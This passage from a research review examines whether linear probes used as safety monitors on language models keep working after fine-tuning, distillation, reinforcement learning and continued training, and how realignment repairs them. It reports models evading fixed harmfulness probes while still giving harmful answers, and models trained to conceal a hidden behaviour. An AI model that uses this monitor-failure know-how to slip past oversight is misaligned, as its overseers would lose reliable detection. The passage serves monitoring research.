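AUROC = Φ(δ/√2)

This curve flattens near 1. If an update removes 20% of the separation δ, a probe that starts at 0.993 falls to 0.975, while one that starts at 0.848 falls to 0.795, a drop about three times as large. The weaker probe is also much closer to the 0.70 threshold for an operational failure.

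Converting the medians in the table this way suggests that the privacy monitor lost about 32% of its separation, the harmfulness and high-stakes monitors about 12% each, and the refusal-compliance monitor about 8%. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the privacy monitor really was more fragile than the others. They also suggest that the harmfulness and high-stakes monitors were about equally fragile, although big drops were more common for harmfulness (36%) than for high-stakes (21%).

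Duan proposes that personal information occupies directions along which activations vary little, so fine-tuning easily displaces them. Another possible explanation is that the privacy adapter retrained exactly what the privacy monitor measures. This can't fully explain the monitor's losses, because in a smaller set of tests with three fine-tuning updates, it lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each, including updates aimed at safety. The second explanation fits the harmfulness monitor better, since that monitor lost the most under the safety updates and only 0.017 under the privacy update.

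### Predicting which probes will fail

An operator with many probes might not have time to retest them all after every update. Duan therefore trained statistical models to predict the change in AUROC from facts available beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the class means. Duan compared these models with simpler predictors that used the average change for similar cells, such as those with the same monitor and layer.

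Duan tested the predictors on unfamiliar cases by leaving out one group of cells at a time. The table shows the average Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the predicted order of the changes matches the actual order.

| Group left out | Best lookup | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 12 updates | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
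| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The learned predictor met the criterion Duan had set, an improvement of 0.05 in at least two of the four tests. If an operator could recheck only 30% of the cells, ranking them with this predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the simpler methods. Most of the predictive power came from knowing the model, monitor, update and layer, which alone gave a correlation of 0.67. Adding everything else raised it to 0.70.

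Two of the tests are easier than they look. When Duan left out a LoRA update, its nearly identical merged copy could stay in the training data, and leaving out the whole LoRA family still left all the merged copies. The learned predictor could use an adapter's purpose to connect it to its merged copy, while the lookup fell back on broader averages. The improvement for one unseen model, 0.03, is probably a better guide to what an operator would gain on a new model, although it is based on only two models.

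### Probes that survived distillation and instruction tuning

Tsatsos found much smaller losses, even though the models had changed much more. Tsatsos applied the XSTest probe for each of the four base models to two successors: the developer's instruction-tuned model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos kept the probe's weights, threshold and activation scaling from the base model. The table shows AUROC on prompt types absent from the training data.

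| Base model | Base model | Distilled, frozen probe | Distilled, native probe | Instruction-tuned, frozen probe | Instruction-tuned, native probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

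The frozen probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 from its value on the base model, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on the OR-Bench prompts, which came from another source. Any drops were small, even though distillation rotated the direction between the class means by 30 to 35 degrees.

The frozen probes compare less favourably with the native probes. Unsafe and safe prompts were easier to separate in the successors than in the base models, and the frozen probes captured only some of this improvement. They scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than the native probes on XSTest. On OR-Bench, the frozen probe for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.755, compared with 0.815 for the native one. The old probes still work as well as before, but it might be worth training new ones.

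The losses also varied by topic. In a version of the analysis with one fixed layer per model, the frozen probe on distilled Llama lost 0.019 overall but 0.125 on prompts about historical events. Tsatsos describes the observed accuracies as similar but does not claim to have proved them equal. The 95% intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045, and they are somewhat too narrow because the test groups shared most of their training data.

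Tsatsos also tried models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, but left them out of the main study. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, so they barely tested whether a probe still works after its model changes.

### Losses on the same prompts

Duan's refusal-compliance monitor and Tsatsos's probes were both trained on XSTest, and both mostly survived fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest and followed most of Duan's procedure but found clear losses, so the first two results are not enough to conclude that the refusal-compliance distinction is unusually robust.

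They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and one of Duan's models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained probes on 315 XSTest prompts and tested them on the other 135, again using the final token and the same six layers. They then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. They trained the models to reproduce the original answer for half of these examples and to give one of five fixed refusals for the other half, which were unsafe.

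The table shows the average change in AUROC. For fine-tuning, each value averages nine runs.

| Update | Standard probe, 3B | Standard probe, 7B | Anchored probe, 3B | Anchored probe, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | −0.036 | −0.002 | −0.003 | +0.001 |
| 8-bit quantization | −0.023 | −0.003 | −0.003 | −0.001 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.093 | −0.048 | −0.042 | −0.001 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.058 | −0.033 | −0.012 |
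| LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.081 | −0.033 | −0.003 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −0.080 | −0.051 | −0.036 | −0.004 |

The standard probes' scores fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller model and by 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger one. Quantization lowered them much less, as in Duan's experiment. Most of its effect on the 3B model came from a single layer.

Bakker and Louizos propose anchored probes. An anchored probe takes as input the angles between an activation and the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, rather than the activation's coordinates. They used the 315 training prompts as anchors and joined the activations from all six layers into one vector before measuring the angles.

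It isn't clear that the anchors caused the smaller losses. The standard results are averages over six single-layer probes, while the anchored probe uses all six layers together. The anchored probes that Bakker and Louizos built from one layer at a time lost 0.065 to 0.130 on the fine-tuned 7B model, more than the standard probes did in every case. Combining layers may therefore matter more than using angles. A standard probe trained on all six layers would help separate the two effects.

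### Where in the prompt the probe takes its activation

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes on six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and tested them on the fully post-trained versions, and vice versa. The task was to tell whether a German text came from a person or an AI, and each prompt presented the text before asking the question. One set of probes used the average activation over the tokens of the text, and the other used the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

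Over the text, the probes transferred with little loss. At every depth, the separation δ fell by 0.15 or less on average, compared with a probe trained and tested on the same version. The longer texts are weaker evidence of transfer because the probes separated many of them almost perfectly, which could hide a loss. The short chat messages were a better test, with δ between 1.30 and 2.48, and the largest loss on them was 0.16. For a probe that starts at δ = 1.9, this would lower the AUROC from about 0.91 to 0.89.

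At the last token, the loss of separation grew with depth, averaging between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. A fall from 2.5 to 1.5, for example, would lower the AUROC from about 0.96 to 0.86. Most probes still transferred partially, but for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper texts, almost no separation remained.

This difference makes sense because the model produces its answer from the last token's activation, so training that changes the answers has to change something there. An activation in the middle of the text mainly has to represent the text. In four of the six model families, native probes at the last token also did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training, so some information there became harder to extract.

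### Why the results differ

The four main studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Duan | Bakker and Louizos | Tsatsos | Laubrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Instruction-tuned, 2B and 7B | Instruction-tuned, 3B and 7B | Base, 7B to 32B | Base, 4B to 12B |
| Change | LoRA or QLoRA adapter | LoRA or QLoRA adapter | Distillation or instruction tuning | Full post-training |
| Activation | Last token, chat format | Last token of the prompt | Average of last eight tokens, plain text | Average over the text, or last token of the prompt |
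| Layers | Six fixed layers | Six fixed layers | Best layer on training data, with a check of all layers | All layers |
| Result for frozen probes | Big drops in 43–54% of cells | AUROC down by 0.05 to 0.10 | AUROC changed by −0.01 to +0.03 on XSTest | Small losses in the text, larger ones at the last token |

**Token position** is the explanation with the most direct support. Duan used chat-formatted prompts, which end with markers that open the model's turn, so the probes read an activation close to the start of the answer. Tsatsos used plain text with nothing after the request, so all eight tokens were part of the request. Laubrock's results suggest that losses should be larger in Duan's setup. In a small check on 12 cells, Duan also found that probes on the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. But position doesn't explain everything, because Duan's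 XSTest probes used the last token and mostly still worked after fine-tuning.

Pooling, or averaging over tokens, could help by itself. If fine-tuning moved the scores of eight tokens by independent random amounts, their average would move only about a third as much as a single score. None of these studies varied pooling separately from position. Laubrock's comparison changed both, because the text probes averaged over many tokens and the other probes used only one.

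The choice of layer probably matters little. Tsatsos tested a difference-of-means probe at every layer, and the largest loss at any layer of any successor was 0.030. Duan found losses at most layers after fine-tuning.

**Model size** may matter. In Bakker and Louizos's experiment, the 3B model lost more than the 7B model under every update, but that compares only two models. Size also can't explain why their 7B model lost at least 0.048 while Tsatsos's 7B and 8B models lost at most 0.011.

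The effect of chat format remains untested. Tsatsos ran the instruction-tuned models without the chat format they were trained on, so that each received exactly the same tokens as its base model. But a deployed chat model receives formatted conversations, and a probe trained on plain text might do worse on those.

Some evidence suggests that **the target of the tuning** affects whether a probe still works. Bakker and Louizos taught their models when to refuse, which is closely related to the difference between XSTest's two classes. Their use of five fixed refusals may also have concentrated the change at the token just before the answer. Distillation on reasoning examples had no such narrow target. Yet Duan's safety adapters also trained refusals and left most of the XSTest probes intact. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of the same judgment that the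 probes measured. The model's answers changed greatly, but the probes over the text changed little. Tuning on a related target therefore doesn't always damage a probe, at least not one that uses the text.

The amount of fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict how much a probe's performance will drop. Distillation on 800,000 samples did almost no harm, while refusal training on 256 examples did a lot. Doubling the refusal examples to 512 made little consistent difference.

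Different starting points may also contribute. Tsatsos started with base models, and their fine-tuned versions separated the classes better, which could offset some of the frozen probe's loss in performance. Duan's XSTest probes started at 0.993, so they had almost no room for such a gain.

The XSTest results conflict partly because Duan reports medians, while Bakker and Louizos report means. If the losses at six layers were 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.25, the median would be 0.01 and the mean 0.05. Duan's figures are consistent with a few large losses, since up to 12% of the fine-tuned XSTest cells had a big drop. Different training data for the adapters may explain the rest of the conflict, but nobody has compared them.

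The model family may also matter. Tsatsos tested only Qwen and Llama models. Laubrock found that post-training changed the activations over the text more in Gemma 3 than in OLMo or Apertus, although the Gemma 3 probes still transferred. Duan found the difference between quantization and fine-tuning in both Gemma and Qwen, so the losses aren't limited to one family.

A direct test would apply Duan's adapters to probes at both kinds of position, with and without pooling, and then do the same for Tsatsos's successors. For now, the safest conclusion is that a probe may well survive when the model it monitors is fine-tuned, but neither the amount of training nor the probe's original accuracy is enough to be sure that it will.

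### A preserved ranking is not a preserved threshold

AUROC ignores the threshold, so these results give little evidence about whether a monitor would keep making the same decisions. One of the few direct measurements comes from Tsatsos. At the default threshold, the frozen probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. The AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042, so the probes ranked prompts about as well as before even though they raised more false alarms.

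The other designs mostly remove this effect. Laubrock standardized each version's activations with that version's own means and standard deviations. If fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation, every score shifts by w·c, but subtracting the new mean removes the shift. This suits a study of directions, but a monitor that keeps its original settings would still get the shifted scores. Shrivastava and Holtzman used correlations, which also stay the same if every prediction shifts by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive number.

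Duan measured recall at fixed false-positive rates, as if the operator had reset the threshold after the update. Even then, a small drop in AUROC could accompany a large drop in recall. The high-stakes monitor's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. The normal model above gives almost the same result: when AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.969, recall at that rate falls from 75% to 62%. The recall of a monitor that flags very little traffic depends on the highest-scoring harmless prompts, whereas AUROC weights all harmless prompts equally.

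## Does a probe keep working from one training checkpoint to the next?

Researchers can test probes across training checkpoints in two ways. They can train a new probe at every checkpoint to see when a property becomes decodable, or apply one frozen probe to later checkpoints to see whether the direction it learned still works. The two tests can give very different results on the same model.

Suppose the class means start at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, and training slowly rotates the line between them about the origin. The classes stay equally far apart, so a probe retrained at each checkpoint does equally well every time. A frozen probe that uses only the first coordinate has an accuracy of Φ(2 cos θ), where θ is the angle the line has rotated.

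| Angle turned | Native probe | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98% | 98% |
| 30° | 98% | 96% |
| 60° | 98% | 84% |
| 90° | 98% | 50% |

Someone who saw only the native probe's accuracy would have no sign that anything had moved.

### New probes at every checkpoint

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, trained new probes at each of the 360 checkpoints that the LLM360 project released from the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model. With one probe for each of the model's 32 layers, this came to 11,520 linear classifiers for each of five properties, including whether a statement was true, whether it was toxic and whether it contained random changes of case. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. Linear probes could therefore separate these classes long before pretraining ended. But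 because each checkpoint had its own probes, the accuracies don't show whether the direction separating the classes stayed the same or changed between checkpoints.

Qian and colleagues also took the difference-of-means direction for truthfulness from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of AmberChat, the chat model that LLM360 later made from the same run. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 39% to 73%. A direction from AmberChat itself raised it to 70%. The older direction evidently still affected truthfulness in the later model. But a direction that steers a model well doesn't always classify its activations well, and Qian and colleagues didn't use the old direction to classify AmberChat's activations.

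New probes can also show that information has disappeared. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, together with extra linear classifiers that rewarded it for keeping certain facts easy to decode. The facts were which of 64 common words had appeared recently and which of them was eight tokens back. Dingeto then removed the extra classifiers, continued training on ordinary web text, and fitted new probes at each checkpoint. A control model never had the extra classifiers.

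| Further training steps | Recent words, AUROC | Recent words, control | Word eight tokens back, accuracy | Word eight tokens back, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 99% | 12% |
| 250 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 32% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 18% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 17% | 14% |

After 250 steps, a linear probe could no longer decode most of the added information, probably because the model didn't need it to predict text. The loss was just as large when Dingeto used new text from the original source, so the change of text didn't cause it. Using the extra classifiers again at every tenth step preserved most of the information. Each result comes from a single run.

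A frozen probe would have failed here too, but adjusting its direction would not have fixed it. When a frozen probe fails, researchers need a native probe, trained on the new checkpoint, to find out whether the information is now encoded in a different direction or is no longer there.

### A fast decay in small models

Dingeto also tested frozen probes on later checkpoints. Their performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. A linear mapping from the new activations back to the old ones restored it, so the information was still present in the new activations.

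Dingeto doesn't name the models in this experiment, but the number of runs matches that of the smallest models in the study. These have 8 layers and activations of 256 numbers, and Dingeto trained them from scratch on 120,000 artificial stories, each made by filling in a template with a name, a place, an object and so on. Other training runs on these models lasted 3,000 steps, so 1,500 steps would be a substantial part of their training. A large model updated lightly late in its development may behave quite differently.

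The study also reports failure in "all six pairs", which come from applying the probes of each of three models to the other two. These models started from different random weights and, like Llama and Mistral in the previous section, never shared any, so the pairs don't measure change over time.

### A slow decay in OLMo 3 and Apertus

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, reused probes across a much longer stretch of training. Their probes read a model's activations for a question and predict whether it will answer correctly. A developer could use these predictions to follow a model's progress without generating thousands of answers at every checkpoint. The questions came from six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. To calculate the AUROC, they counted a question as solved if the model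 got it right in at least half of its attempts.

The most successful probe was a small transformer that received the activations from every layer. Another type used LoRA, adding trainable matrices to the model's weights so that the model itself output the prediction. The table shows results for OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with frozen probes from the 200,000-step checkpoint.

| Tested at step | Small transformer, frozen | Small transformer, native | LoRA probe, frozen | LoRA probe, native |
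|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| 400,000 | 0.735 | 0.749 | 0.632 | 0.673 |
| 800,000 | 0.763 | 0.789 | 0.613 | 0.676 |
| 1,400,000 | 0.741 | 0.771 | 0.583 | 0.674 |
| Final checkpoint | 0.751 | | 0.568 | |

The small transformer lost almost no performance over more than a million steps and stayed within 0.03 of a native probe, while the LoRA probe lost most of its advantage over chance. The LoRA probe's added matrices had been trained for one particular set of weights, and Liu and colleagues argue that the matrices became obsolete as those weights changed.

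On Apertus-8B, another open model, a small transformer probe trained on the 400,000-step checkpoint dropped from a score of 0.781 to 0.743 when applied to the final checkpoint. A probe trained on the final checkpoint itself scored 0.786. Frozen probes also held up within OLMo 3's post-training. For the reasoning version, a probe trained at step 200 scored 0.787 at step 1,200, slightly above the 0.778 of a probe trained at step 1,200.

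None of these results concerns a linear probe. Liu and colleagues did train a linear baseline, which averaged the predictions of linear regressions fitted at each layer, but they ran their forward tests only on the two neural-network probes. At 800,000 steps, the linear baseline had an AUROC of 0.581, compared with 0.789 for the small transformer, and it was at chance on the two mathematics benchmarks. With scores this low, it had little room to get worse at later checkpoints.

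Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and success is an invariant property of the model's architecture. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to recognize hard questions. A question that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the next, so a probe that predicted difficulty from the wording could keep its AUROC even if it learned little about the model's current abilities. A text-only baseline would test this, but the study didn't include one. Its two baselines, the linear one and a prediction from the model's loss, both depend on the model.

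One of their experiments supports the simpler explanation. They added random noise to the weights of the 800,000-step checkpoint, which lowered its average score from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe's average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, less than a third of the drop in the score. Its AUROC was still 0.76 because it continued to rank easy questions above hard ones.

### Reinforcement learning

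Reinforcement learning, often one of the last stages of training, rewards a model for good outputs. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos left out of the main study had almost the same activations as their base models. Their average cosines were at least 0.9998, an angle of at most about one degree, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. On the reinforcement-learning checkpoints, the frozen probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

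Even a cosine this high doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep working. Suppose activations have a length of 100 and the class means are 4 apart. In these models, activations moved by up to 1.8% of their length, which would be 1.8 here. If all of that movement were along the probe's direction, it could cancel almost half of the gap between the classes. If the movement were in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, its component along the probe's direction would be only about 0.03. The tiny changes in AUROC suggest that the movement had little effect on the class separation Tsatsos measured.

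Tsatsos warns against generalizing to all reinforcement learning, and a much smaller model gave a very different result. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. At each layer, Nabi computed the difference-of-means direction between mathematics problems and factual questions. The cosine between the two versions' directions averaged only 0.45, and at the final layer the activations had an average cosine of 0.49. New probes still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly in both versions.

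Nabi didn't test a frozen probe, and a cosine of 0.45 doesn't mean that one would have failed. If each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, a frozen probe keeps 45% of the separation. Its AUROC would fall only from 1.00 to 0.99 for classes 8 standard deviations apart, but from 0.96 to 0.79 for classes 2.5 apart. Mathematics problems and factual questions are very easy to tell apart (a classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.99), so a frozen probe might have kept working. Nabi also used a checkpoint that someone else had trained, so it isn't clear which part of the training changed the direction.

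### Probes for truth after new beliefs

Some training is meant to change which claims a model treats as true. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on artificial documents that described invented companies and a hidden behaviour, such as promoting animal welfare. They compared direct training, which trains a finished chat model on the documents, with grafting, which trains the base model on them and then adds the resulting weight changes to the chat model.

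They also trained linear truth probes on the original chat model, using unrelated factual statements, and applied the probes to the altered versions. The table gives the probes' AUROC for separating statements about real things from those about fictional ones, averaged over four hidden behaviours. Later training taught the models to conceal the behaviour.

| Version of the chat model | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B |
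|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grafted | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Trained directly | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Grafted, then taught concealment | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Trained directly, then taught concealment | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On Qwen, the frozen probes lost about twice as much performance after direct training as after grafting. They recovered much of the loss after the concealment training, so a probe's performance doesn't have to decline steadily as training continues. On Llama, the probes barely changed under either method.

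The probes may have scored lower on Qwen because direct training made the model's own representation of what is real less accurate. Even a probe that read this representation perfectly would then score lower. After direct training, the model was much more likely to treat invented things as real, including some that never appeared in the documents. The average probability it gave to a thing being real was originally 87 percentage points higher for real things than for made-up ones, and direct training cut this gap to 31 points. Comparing the frozen probe with a native one on the same statements would help distinguish a change in the model's representation from a failure of the frozen probe to read it.

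Direct training also shrank the gap in Llama's answers, from 78 points to 23, but the frozen probe's AUROC fell by only 0.02. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because a gap can shrink while every real thing still ranks above every invented one. But Nutter and colleagues' results suggest that a probe can keep its accuracy on true and false statements even when the model's answers change considerably.

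### When training uses the probe

None of these experiments used feedback from the probe to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by contrast, used probes for harmfulness and dishonesty as the training signal, which created an incentive to change the activations that the probes read.

When the harmfulness probes were held fixed during training, they soon stopped flagging answers as harmful, but the models continued to give many harmful answers. When the probes were updated throughout training, harmful answers became much less common. Honesty on the MASK benchmark also improved with updated probes, from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

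The researchers then trained new linear probes on the models that had learned from updated probes. The new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, within 0.03 of probes on the original models. These scores show that both properties were still decodable, but they don't establish that the new probes would work in other situations, because the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. A good score from a fixed probe that helped train the model is weak evidence of good behaviour, so an auditor would need a new probe and a separate test of what the model does.

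### How far and when the weights move

The number of training steps is a poor predictor of whether a frozen probe will keep working. Dingeto's probes failed within 1,500 steps, while the small transformer on OLMo 3 kept working for more than a million. The models and probes were very different, but how much a step changes the weights also depends on the learning rate and on how much the model still has to learn.

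The distance between old and new activations is more informative, though mainly when it is small. In Tsatsos's reinforcement-learning checkpoints, the activations had hardly moved, and the probes worked as before. In the distilled models, the activations had moved much further, yet the probes still worked nearly as well. A large distance is therefore a reason to retest a probe, but it doesn't show that the probe has failed.

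How well a probe transfers may also depend on the stage of training. At OLMo 3's 400,000-step and 600,000-step checkpoints, small transformers trained on the checkpoint from 200,000 steps earlier scored 0.012 to 0.015 lower than those trained on the checkpoint being tested. At each later checkpoint up to 1.4 million steps, the difference was at most 0.006. The model's representations could be settling early in pretraining, which the early rise in Qian and colleagues' probe accuracy also suggests. But the differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

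There is very little direct evidence on whether frozen linear probes keep working as large models train. Dingeto's decay result probably comes from tiny models, and Liu and colleagues' long-range results come from nonlinear probes. Tsatsos tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, but reinforcement learning had barely changed them. Nutter and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model, but only after one kind of training on artificial documents. The public checkpoints of OLMo 3 and LLM360's model would allow a much better test. Researchers could train a linear probe at each checkpoint, apply it to all the later ones, and compare it with each later checkpoint's native probe.

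## Why does a probe fail when the information is still there, and can it be repaired?

If an update turns an activation x into x′, the score of a frozen linear probe with weight vector w changes by w·(x′ − x), so only movement along w affects the score. A small movement along w can therefore ruin a probe that a much larger movement perpendicular to w would leave unaffected.

### The geometry of a changed model

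A probe with weights w = (1, 0) uses only the first of two coordinates. If an update adds 5 to the second coordinate of every activation, the probe's scores don't change. The same is true of any movement at right angles to w.

If the update instead subtracts 1 from the first coordinate, every score falls by 1. As in the earlier table of shifted scores, the AUROC stays the same, but the threshold is now in the wrong place.

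A rotation does change the ranking. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and class means δ apart, the AUROC is Φ(δ/√2), as before, because the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has mean δ and standard deviation √2. Now suppose both classes are round Gaussian clouds and the update turns the line between their centres by an angle θ. The centres are then only δ·cos θ apart along w, and the spread hasn't changed, so

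AUROC = Φ(δ·cos θ / √2)

For a probe that starts at 0.93, this gives:

| Rotation | Separation along w | AUROC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.09 | 0.93 |
| 30° | 1.81 | 0.90 |
| 60° | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 120° | −1.04 | 0.23 |

A native probe would score 0.93 in every row. The frozen probe's loss is small at first because the cosine changes slowly near 0°, and beyond 90° the ranking reverses. An update can also spread each class out along w. If the spread doubles and the means stay fixed, the frozen probe loses as much as it would from a 60° rotation.

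### Rotations in real models

Tsatsos computed the direction from the average safe XSTest prompt to the average unsafe one in each base model and its successor, then measured the angle between the two directions. A few coordinates of the residual stream hold very large values and can dominate the result, so Tsatsos first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Without this step, the cosine for one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were left out.

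Tsatsos also converted each AUROC to a separation, δ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and divided the frozen probe's separation by the native probe's. If each class's activations spread equally in all directions, this ratio should equal cos θ.

| Successor | Rotation | Predicted share | Actual share | Change in AUROC from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 35° | 0.82 | 0.98 | −0.003 |
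| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35° | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31° | 0.86 | 0.92 | +0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 31° | 0.86 | 0.95 | +0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 34° | 0.83 | 0.91 | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24° | 0.91 | 0.90 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 17° | 0.95 | 0.88 | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 17° | 0.96 | 0.99 | +0.006 |

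In all four distilled models, the frozen probe kept a larger share of the separation than the angle predicts. The evidence is weak, because each share has a margin of error between 0.11 and 0.19, and the instruction-tuned models fell on both sides of the prediction. The angle also had no clear relation to the change in AUROC.

The angle can be a poor guide to how much a frozen probe loses. Suppose instead that the class means differ by 2 in the first coordinate, and fine-tuning leaves that difference alone but adds a difference of 1.2 in the second. The line between the means turns by 31°, but a frozen probe on the first coordinate still has an AUROC of 0.92. A native probe can use both coordinates and reach 0.95. Similarly, in most of these models, the frozen probes did about as well as before and native probes did better.

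The same example can explain why a frozen probe might keep more than cos θ of the available separation. If the second coordinate is noisy, with a standard deviation of 3, the best native probe gains almost nothing from it. The frozen probe then keeps 98% of the available separation, although the angle is still 31° (cosine 0.86).

Safety training could explain why the direction for harmful requests rotates, so Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, the label was the half of the prompt groups that a prompt belonged to. The others used prompt length, capitalised words, and whether the prompt began with "How". Distillation rotated these directions by similar amounts, and it rotated the length direction more than the safety direction in every family. Correcting for sampling noise changed the cosines by at most 0.03, so the rotations were real, but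 they seem to be a general effect of distillation.

### Has the information moved or gone?

Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and the median cell recovered 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probe had lost. So in a typical cell, a linear probe could still separate the classes but needed a different direction. The median doesn't rule out a few cells where the information was gone.

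Dingeto deliberately caused this kind of information loss. The experiment used a system that describes an activation in words and then reconstructs the activation from the description. Dingeto trained the underlying model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. A reconstruction keeps only part of an activation, so training towards it removes the rest. The model predicted text as well as before, but facts about the story that a probe could previously decode disappeared from the activations, and new probes couldn't find them either.

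### How realignment works

When the information has only moved, an operator can map the new activations back to the old coordinates. This is called realignment, and it needs no labels:

1. Choose a set of prompts, preferably similar to those the probe will monitor.
2. Run each prompt through both versions of the model, and record the old activation xᵢ and the new activation x′ᵢ at the probe's layer and token position.
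3. Find the matrix A and the vector c that make the total error Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − (A x′ᵢ + c)‖² as small as possible.
4. For each prompt the probe has to judge, compute the new activation x′ and apply the frozen probe to A x′ + c.

The last step adds almost no cost when the monitor runs, because

w·(A x′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is another linear probe, with weights Aᵀw and a new constant. The operator can calculate both once and then discard the map.

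For example, suppose an update rotates every activation by 90° and then adds 1 to the first coordinate, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (1 − x₂, x₁). A positive example at (2, 0.5) moves to (0.5, 2), and a negative one at (−2, 0.5) moves to (0.5, −2). A frozen probe with w = (1, 0) now gives both a score of 0.5. Comparing the activations of a few inputs before and after the update can show that the old first coordinate is the new second one. The realigned probe reads that coordinate and scores the two examples 2 and −2, as before.

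The new activations alone wouldn't be enough. They form two groups, one above the other, but their positions don't show which group used to score high. Only pairing them with the old activations shows that. Duan tested this by shuffling the pairs before fitting the map, and separately by using random rotations. Both made the probes perform much worse than leaving the probes unchanged.

Repairing the probe therefore requires the old model or activations saved from it. An operator can save activations for a fixed set of prompts before retiring the model. For 7,000 prompts, with 4,096 numbers per activation and 16 bits per number, these take up about 57 megabytes per layer.

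### How well realignment works

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells from three fine-tuning updates, using alignment prompts that were not in the test data. In 105 cells the probe hadn't declined enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so Duan never needed the more demanding remedies of recalibrating the scores, training on a few labels, or retraining completely.

The standard for a repair was lenient: a cell passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. The actual recoveries were much better. The privacy monitor had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmfulness monitor returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. These are the best label-free results Duan obtained, so they may be slightly optimistic.

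In Dingeto's experiments, a map fitted to about 7,000 pairs restored native performance in all three training runs whose probes had decayed and in all six pairs of separately trained models.

Dingeto then restricted the map to see what kind of change it had to undo. Rotation alone recovered about half of the loss. Changes of rank 1 or 4, which can alter activations along only one or four directions, recovered almost nothing. A non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64, which can stretch or skew the space along that many directions, was needed to recover nearly all of the loss. So the drift involved more than rotation, although only one of the three pairs in this analysis came from continued training of a single model.

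Fitting a full map may take far more data in a large model. Dingeto's experiment used 7,000 pairs, or about 27 per dimension if the activations had 256 dimensions, as seems likely. Keeping that ratio for activations with 4,096 dimensions would take about 112,000 pairs. Restricting the map, for instance to rotations, reduces the data needed.

### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

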